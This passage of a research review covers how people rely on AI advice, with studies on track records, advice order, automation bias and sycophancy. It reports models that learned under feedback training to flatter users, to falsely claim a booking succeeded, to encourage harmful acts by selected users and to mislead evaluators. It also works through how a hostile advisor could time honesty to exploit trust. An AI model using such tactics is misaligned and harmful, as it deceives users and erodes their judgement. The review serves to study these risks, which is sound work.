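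The 2014 paper also describes an exercise by Australia's financial regulator that looked at real advice meetings. Over 80% of the people who met an adviser said they trusted the adviser, but only 5% had received good advice by objective standards.

### Testing track records with AI assistants

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether an AI assistant's track record affects how much people rely on it. The researchers told the assistants which answer to argue for and allowed them to make up false information. The results therefore show how vulnerable people are to a misleading assistant, not whether a model would mislead them on its own.

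Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball would be smoother than an exact model of the Earth the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again.

The first four conversations established the advisor's record. Depending on the group, the advisor argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In every group, it supported the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and opposed it in the other two. In the fifth conversation, it always opposed the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the advisor's answer.

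| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Previously always right | Previously half right | Previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: AI hint only | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: AI hint only | No | 19% | – | 16% |
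| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after each conversation with the assistant. Its record clearly mattered, but after seeing it give four wrong answers out of four, 61% of participants still accepted its fifth. Participants had been very unsure about that last question, with an average confidence of 21%, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

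On the last question, the assistant argued for a false answer with about half the participants. Only 24 of them had an assistant that had been right four times before, which put them in the position of Sobel's judge facing a patient enemy. The assistant persuaded 96% of those 24.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students but gave them no feedback. The assistant's record then had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was, even when an assistant that had been wrong every time was compared with one that had always been right.

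Experiment 3 was a harder test. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the false answer. Some participants had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer.

When participants received feedback, an assistant that had been right four times talked 67% of them out of a correct answer, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That 10-point difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an assistant more persuasive.

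Feedback therefore seems to have helped people resist an assistant that had been wrong from the start, cutting its success rate from 48% to 21%. But when an assistant had been honest until the last question, feedback confirmed that honesty and seems to have made the final deception more effective, raising its success rate from 38% to 67%. Jones and colleagues did not test this increase separately, but with around 50 people in each group, chance would not often produce one this large.

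The one-line hints were much less persuasive, so the assistants' arguments mattered a lot. An assistant's record also affected how much participants relied on its hints, which suggests that they were partly just learning whether its answers tended to be right. The experiment gives no firm evidence that conversation itself builds additional trust.

### Why people learned so little without feedback

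These results seem to conflict with those of Pescetelli and Yeung, whose volunteers learned something about their advisors without feedback. The design explains part of the difference. Participants had been confidently right on two of the first four questions and confidently wrong on the other two, so an always-right assistant and an always-wrong one would each agree with them twice. Participants couldn't work out which they had from the amount of agreement or from their own confidence. Pescetelli and Yeung's volunteers also heard from each advisor 100 times, compared with four here.

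In everyday use, people would probably notice sooner that an assistant was always wrong, at least if they knew the subject. They may therefore be less helpless than the experiments without feedback suggest. But a hostile assistant could control how often it agrees with the user, as the researchers did.

Participants without feedback did notice some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, an assistant that was always right persuaded 83% of the participants it contradicted, while one that was always wrong persuaded 53%. At the end, participants also estimated that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors. But those who had resisted the false arguments were no more cautious on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

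Knowing the subject gave only partial protection. In the combined data from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true arguments were barely more persuasive than false ones when participants were 50% confident in their original answer, but succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when participants were 90% confident. But confidence was a poor guide to knowledge, as 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first, but no harder to persuade.

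### AI and human advisors with the same record

For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited 386 American adults online. Of these, 263 received advice, and all 263 got feedback. Some discussed the questions with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and others with another participant who had the same instructions to persuade them. Across all five questions, including those where the advisor supported their original answer, participants' final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time.

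A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisors. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

People may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, which would make its record a better guide to its next answer. A simpler explanation is that the human advisors had trouble explaining even correct answers. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A correct answer does little for an advisor's reputation if the explanation is nonsense. The human advisors were also ordinary people defending randomly assigned answers, so the comparison doesn't show that people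 would trust an AI more than a physicist with an equally good record.

On the first question, before it had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. This rose to 90% after four correct answers, but the rise was small enough to be chance. A comparison that adjusted for how often the AI argued for the truth found a larger rise, from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned it in advance. Most of the difference between good and bad records seems to come from people losing trust when they see errors, which fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that reputations are easier to lose than to gain. A hostile assistant might therefore gain little from a long period of honesty, since people are willing to rely on it from the start.

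Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, and people may be more careful about their own health or savings than about billiard balls. All five conversations took place in one session, and those in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average. Months of use could make people more trusting or better at noticing errors. The experiments also don't show whether adults outside a university would fail to learn without feedback, because all the participants who received no feedback were students.

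### Flattery, and telling error from intent

Jones and colleagues had a language model label the features of all 3,563 conversations to see what the persuasive ones had in common. Flattery had the strongest link with success. When an assistant flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for factors such as the length of the participant's first message and whether the participant had disagreed.

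This doesn't prove that flattery persuaded anyone, because the researchers did not assign it at random and an assistant may flatter people who already seem receptive. Flattery also wasn't essential, since GPT-5 was highly persuasive despite using it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

Participants were poor at working out why an assistant was wrong. After Experiment 1, they rated the likelihood of two explanations for its incorrect statements on a 7-point scale. For the assistant that had always been wrong, they rated honest error 5.7 and an instruction to mislead 5.9. They found both explanations likely and barely favored one over the other, even though the assistant had been following instructions and could have answered correctly without them.

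A user should respond differently to honest mistakes than to deception. If an assistant makes honest mistakes about physics, its advice on other subjects may still be sound. If someone has instructed it to mislead, the user should be most suspicious where that person has the most to gain, however good the assistant's record is elsewhere.

Participants who had seen an assistant give four wrong answers rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them accepted its next answer. This changes the calculation in the two-round example, where the judge ignored the advisor completely after one deception. Let q be the chance that the judge follows the second piece of advice after an honest first round, and p the chance after a deceptive one. The hostile advisor then earns 5q − 1 on average by telling the truth first, and 5p + 1 by deceiving first. It does better by starting honestly only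 if q is more than 0.4 higher than p.

In Experiment 3, where participants had been confident of their answer, the gap between a good and a bad record was 0.67 − 0.21 = 0.46, so telling the truth first would earn slightly more than deceiving both times (2.35 against 2.05). In Experiment 1, where participants had been unsure, the gap was 0.95 − 0.61 = 0.34, and deceiving both times would earn more (4.05 against 3.75). These sums are only an illustration, because the percentages come from after four rounds, not one. But they suggest that when users are unsure of their own answer, even immediate feedback may not give a hostile advisor enough reason to be honest first.

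## Taking advice without an opinion of one's own

In most of the experiments described so far, judges answered a question before they saw any advice. Outside the laboratory, people often ask an assistant because they have no answer. The usual habit of discounting advice in favour of one's own opinion then does little to protect them.

People with no opinion of their own can also use the advice as their starting point. Suppose a man believes his house is worth £300,000 and an advisor says £400,000. If he gives the advice the usual weight of 0.39, he moves up from his own figure to £339,000. A woman with no idea what her house is worth hears the same advice, suspects the figure is too high and takes off a tenth, which leaves her at £360,000. She ends up closer to the advisor's figure than he does, despite her scepticism, because she started from it.

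Without a first estimate, researchers can't calculate each person's weight of advice. They can still give two groups different advice and compare the groups' average answers:

influence of advice = difference between average answers / difference between pieces of advice

If one group hears 20 and averages 34, while another hears 60 and averages 50, the influence is 16/40, or 0.4.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

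Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing people who got advice before making their own estimate with people who made an estimate first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph, with a small bonus for coming within three years. Half saw the advice before the photograph, and half guessed first and could revise their guess after seeing the advice. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was typical of what people would say.

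People who saw the advice first were less confident in it and tended to settle on an age somewhat above or below it. Rader and colleagues call this the push-away effect. People who had already guessed could take advice close to their own guess as confirmation, and then kept to the advice.

Another experiment, with 1,232 people, included some very bad advice, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw such advice before guessing stayed closer to it and were less accurate. Those who guessed first did better with both good and bad advice. Getting advice in either order was better than getting none, though that might not hold if all the advice came from someone trying to mislead.

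Order also matters when the advice is a written opinion. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 Americans imagine buying four products for a friend. For each product, participants read a description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four reviews, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers wrote a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing its judgements, so that a camera's "fast" autofocus became "slow".

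The summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after them. The order hardly changed the influence of the reviews. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

A negative summary shown first moved ratings by about 1.5 points and a positive one by only 0.3, perhaps because the descriptions had already given people a good opinion of the products. A shopping assistant that secretly favours one brand might therefore achieve more by criticising rivals than by praising that brand.

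When the advice is good, seeing it first may do no harm. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85% on average, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone. Those who saw the AI's assessment first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first.

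Answering first had an unexpected drawback in this trial, because the doctors who did so pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. This is a drawback because an advisor that copies the judge's opinion can't correct it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who have thought a decision through are more likely to reveal their view when they ask for advice.

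Answering first may also reduce people's reliance on advice more than it helps them recognise bad advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had made their own assessment first. But *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which reanalysed an experiment on predicting risk, concludes that answering first can improve reliance without necessarily helping people tell when the AI's recommendation is better than their own.

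### Giving up "I don't know"

Someone without an opinion can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice changes how often people do so. All five used the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

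Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those with access to the AI could send it each question live. The later experiments used recordings of its wrong answers. Participants could request these or, in the last experiment, saw them automatically. In Experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

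| Experiment | Participants | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: confidence ratings added | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: frequent reminders of pay | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
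| 3: frequent reminders of pay | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: advice shown unasked | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: advice shown unasked | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" responses in every experiment. Among unpaid participants in Experiments 2 to 4, it also cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. These participants answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as "I don't know" responses.

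Participants with the AI were also much more confident. In Experiment 2, unpaid participants' average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Paid participants averaged 37.7 without the AI and 73.5 with it.

Paying for accuracy made people consult the AI less. In Experiment 3, they asked for its answer on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when paid and 5.27 when unpaid. Payment also raised the share of correct answers among people with AI access, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of payment on declining to answer, but found no sign of this.

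Under these payment rules, an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. The percentages for Experiment 3 imply that, over the six questions, paid participants without the AI lost about 3 cents each and those with the AI lost about 36 cents each. The basic fee for taking part was 30p.

Some of the drop in "I don't know" answers may have come from participants who couldn't be bothered to think. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", and these participants may have found it easy to copy the AI's answer instead. This wouldn't explain why correct answers also became rarer.

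### What questions chosen to fool the AI can show

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI would get wrong to rule out the possibility that participants were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the advice was bad. If an assistant is usually right, it is reasonable to ask it and believe its answer, even when that answer turns out to be wrong.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes a similar objection to an earlier experiment. Researchers told participants that an AI was 85% accurate, showed them examples selected to support this, and then gave them a much less accurate AI. To avoid being misled, participants would have had to ignore an advisor they had good reason to trust. Collins also points out that whatever made participants follow wrong recommendations less often also made them follow correct ones less often.

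The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% is therefore not an estimate of how AI assistants affect people's accuracy in general. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered the film questions correctly, though all three got the character's vehicle wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), tested both right and wrong AI advice in three experiments with 1,372 people. Accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the baseline when the AI was right and fell 15 points below it when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same however often the AI was right, an AI that was right on a share r of questions would change accuracy by

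25r − 15(1 − r) percentage points

This is positive whenever r is above 0.375. An assistant that was right 80% of the time would raise a user's accuracy by 17 points overall, but lower it by 15 points on the fifth of questions it got wrong. A dishonest advisor could choose which questions to get wrong, so questions on which the AI is always wrong are a fair test of how people respond when such an advisor chooses to deceive them.

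### Acting on personal advice

Wrong answers about films do people very little harm, but the trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined what people did about their own problems. About three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, compared with about 60% of the hobby group.

People were most likely to report following advice on moderately severe problems and least likely on the most severe ones. The researchers also had language models rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each recommended action would be. They found no clear link between these stakes and whether people said they followed the advice. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% said they had followed it.

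This suggests that people don't become much more careful as the stakes rise. But the researchers couldn't assign problems at random, and someone with a serious problem has more reason to act. Since nearly all the advice was harmless, following it may often have been the right decision.

Participants were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, which would be unexpected if they were mostly reporting plans they already had. This is only a correlation, but the researchers also randomly varied whether the assistant had personal information about the participant. Having it raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

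Talking through a problem did not lastingly improve well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had only talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Feeling better after taking an assistant's advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good.

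All the figures on following advice come from participants' own reports. Some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and nobody checked whether participants had seen a doctor or applied for a job.

### Automation bias among doctors

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, even when other information contradicts it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. The review cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the AI seem credible. After that, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures for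 inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% and 19.8%.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had up to six written cases to diagnose and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the six cases for one group and no errors for the other. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

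Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations had errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. But no group worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

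*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separated the influence of AI advice from agreement that would have happened without it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

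That difference could be due to chance, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Still, the 38.8% is a reason not to blame every shared mistake on automation bias. The doctors also included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6%) than without it (62.3%).

Doctors can be misled by an AI even after committing to an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answers and sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% before seeing the AI's answers to 82.6% after. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer only 64.6% of the time.

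Most of the doctors' resistance disappeared when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer. They kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found the AI's answer plausible may have read its sources more generously. But the results suggest that a convincing citation would help a dishonest advisor persuade someone who already has an opinion.

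### Speaking first and unasked

Unasked advice reaches people who would not have asked for it. This made little difference in the film experiments, because participants who received advice only on request asked for it on 88% of questions when unpaid and 76% when paid. The difference could be much larger in everyday life, where people make many decisions without consulting an assistant but still see AI summaries at the top of their search results.

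In Experiment 4, unpaid participants without AI answered "I don't know" to 35% of the questions, got 27% right and got 38% wrong. When advice appeared automatically, they answered "I don't know" to 1%, got 7% right and got 92% wrong. Of the 54-point increase in wrong answers, 34 points correspond to the drop in "I don't know" answers and 20 to the drop in correct answers.

Much of what a dishonest advisor gains from giving unsolicited advice may come from people who would otherwise have done nothing. An investor who doesn't understand a product may leave their money in the bank. If an assistant recommends the product before the investor has formed an opinion, it has no opposing view to overcome, and the investor may feel confident enough to buy.

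Speaking first also has disadvantages for an advisor. Moderately slanted advice may lose some of its influence through the push-away effect, so an advisor has more to gain from going first if it intends to exaggerate heavily. An advisor that speaks first also can't tailor its recommendation to the user's opinion unless it already knows that opinion from earlier conversations.

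## Agreement and flattery, and how training for approval can reward them

Users often state their own view when they ask an assistant for advice, so the assistant can agree with it. Agreeing makes an advisor seem accurate, and an assistant can pick up the habit in training even if nobody wanted it to.

### Why agreement looks like accuracy

In Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, volunteers who never learned the correct answers put the most trust in advisors who often agreed with them. This is reasonable, because anyone who thinks they are usually right has to conclude that an advisor who shares their view is usually right too. But how accurate the advisor seems then depends on how accurate that person thinks they are.

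Suppose a judge thinks they get 80% of yes-or-no questions right but really gets 60% right. One advisor always agrees with the judge, so it is also right 60% of the time. Another is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently, so it agrees with the judge on 58% of questions. If the judge counts each agreement as 80% likely to be right and each disagreement as 20% likely, the advisor that always agrees appears to be right 80% of the time. The better advisor appears to be right only 55% of the time:

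(0.58 × 0.8) + (0.42 × 0.2) ≈ 0.55

A judge who was less confident in their own answers would still rank the flatterer first. If they put their own accuracy at 60%, they would rate the flatterer at 60% and the other advisor at 52%. The judge could catch the flatterer by learning some of the correct answers, or by noticing that it agrees with the judge's wild guesses as readily as with answers the judge is sure of. The first check may not work for advice about a quarrel with a friend or partner, because there may be no correct answer.

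### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The researchers gave the models 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

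On the general requests, people affirmed the user in 39% of their answers, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The Decoder gives a range of 38 to 55 points for individual models. Cheng and colleagues also picked Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The widely quoted figure that AI affirms users "49% more often" than people appears to be the average of the percentage-point gaps for the general requests and the Reddit posts.

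These rates leave out answers that took no clear side. For the general requests, the median model's rate is based on only 885 answers, so it would be wrong to conclude that the models approved of nearly everything people asked about.

The approval was often indirect. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had misled their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

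Critics have questioned the human side of the comparison, much of which came from Reddit. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life, where people also flatter each other. In their reply, reposted as *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues argue that strangers with no stake in the dispute are a suitable comparison because many users expect an AI to be a neutral outsider. They got similar results with paid online workers in place of Reddit users, but accept that they don't know how close friends would compare.

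Meng's objection is strongest for the Reddit posts. The human rate there is 0% only because of how the researchers chose the posts, so any advisor who ever took the poster's side would look sycophantic. The gap on general requests is harder to dismiss, and Maier and colleagues found a similar one in their donation experiment, which did not involve Reddit.

### What taking the user's side does to the user

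Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, who received advice that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong and read a single reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of affirming advice compared with disapproving advice, in points on 7-point scales.

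| Outcome | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI label (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the advisor's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the advisor's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
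| Intention to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who had received affirming advice were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person in the conflict (50%, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproving advice).

A warm, human-like style did not change the effect of affirmation on people's judgement of the conflict. Participants trusted the advice more when it was labelled as written by a human, but affirmation swayed them just as much when it was labelled as written by an AI. Affirmation had more effect on people who saw the advisor as objective, and according to Stanford University, participants rated the affirming and disapproving AI as equally objective.

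The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group that received neutral advice or no advice. The gap could have arisen because affirming advice made people more stubborn, because disapproving advice made them more willing to apologise, or both. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became more certain they were right may have been right.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without AI, and their results are more reassuring. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as choosing investments or dividing money with another person. They said which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The standard AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions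 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without AI. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had a weaker effect, but it didn't leave people further apart than they were without AI. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82% had expected AI advice to push people with opposite leanings apart.

The two papers may be compatible because even a slanted answer about investments can contain facts the user hadn't considered, while in a quarrel the assistant has only the user's account to go on. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

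### How training turns approval into a habit

An assistant can learn to agree with and flatter people without anyone instructing it to. In one common form of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores new answers by how much people would probably like them. They then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters may prefer an answer because it is true, because it pleases them, or because it sounds convincing, and the score doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

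Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process increases sycophancy. In their idealised model, training changes the probability of each answer as follows, after which all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Take a user who believes something false and an assistant that can either agree or correct the user. If raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability p, a standard reward model scores it higher by the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The odds that the assistant agrees then change by a simple factor:

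new odds of agreeing = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^β

Suppose the assistant agrees with the false belief 30% of the time before training, and raters prefer agreement 60% of the time. Training raises that 30% to 39% if β is 1, to 59% if β is 3 and to 76% if β is 5. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the assistant to agree most of the time. If raters instead prefer the correction 60% of the time, training with a β of 3 cuts agreement to 11%.

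Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor agreement or correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

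So truthful answers scored higher more often than not. But these questions had known answers, and raters have less to go on when somebody asks whether to leave their job. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. They also cite a problem in 2025 that OpenAI attributed to giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked.

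### When users do the rating

Developers can also train a model on users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and another model supplied their ratings. The researchers then trained it towards the highly rated conversations and repeated the process.

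Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give poor ratings if the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lies stopped, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

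In a setting that resembled therapy, some simulated users gave good ratings to an assistant that encouraged their drug use or violence. Even when just 2% of users gave such ratings, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change, because few of their questions would trigger the behaviour.

The researchers built these settings so that harmful answers earned better ratings, and no real person took part. The experiments therefore show what training can produce when some users reward bad advice, not how often this happens in commercial products. The effect was milder in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), where training with feedback from simulated users, 10% of whom were biased, raised a model's rate of deception from about 27% to 31%.

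### Answers that convince without being correct

Training for approval can also reward answers that merely look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators, who were paid more for being accurate, had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. After training, they approved more of the models' work, but it was correct hardly more often than before.

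| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments on the same task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tried.

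The experiment had serious flaws that weaken it as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the software had cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model didn't see the text at all. The original paper mentioned neither flaw.

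Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general user preferences, with complete texts and a newer model. In this rerun, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. The problem was less severe for programs, where about a third of the task descriptions had been cut.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that real supervisors often don't have time to read a long source either, so withholding it from the reward model was realistic. That fairly describes many raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the text from the model that had to answer. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that training for approval can reward persuasion alone when a model can't find the right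 answer and the rater can't check it.

### What newer models do

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. *Narration-of-Thought* (June 2026) reported that newer models almost never failed simple tests, such as keeping a correct answer when the user objected. Social situations were harder for them. On one measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's slanted framing of a conflict in half the cases, but the sample contained only ten prompts.

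*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in September, in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and kept pushing for the answer they wanted. The models often gave in. Instructing them to put accuracy first reduced this but made them colder towards upset users. The test probably overstates how often models give in during ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that another model had already failed.

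Developers' own measurements suggest that sycophancy is slowly declining. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites an automated audit by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy, on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. But Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend in sycophancy over time.

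### Pleasing users, winning trust and using it

The evidence differs greatly for three claims that are easy to confuse: that models please users, that pleasing users wins their trust, and that a model uses this trust to pursue an aim of its own.

There is good evidence that models flatter users and tend to agree with them. Several teams have found this with different models and methods, and how training can cause it is well understood. The extent of this behavior in ordinary conversations with newer models remains uncertain.

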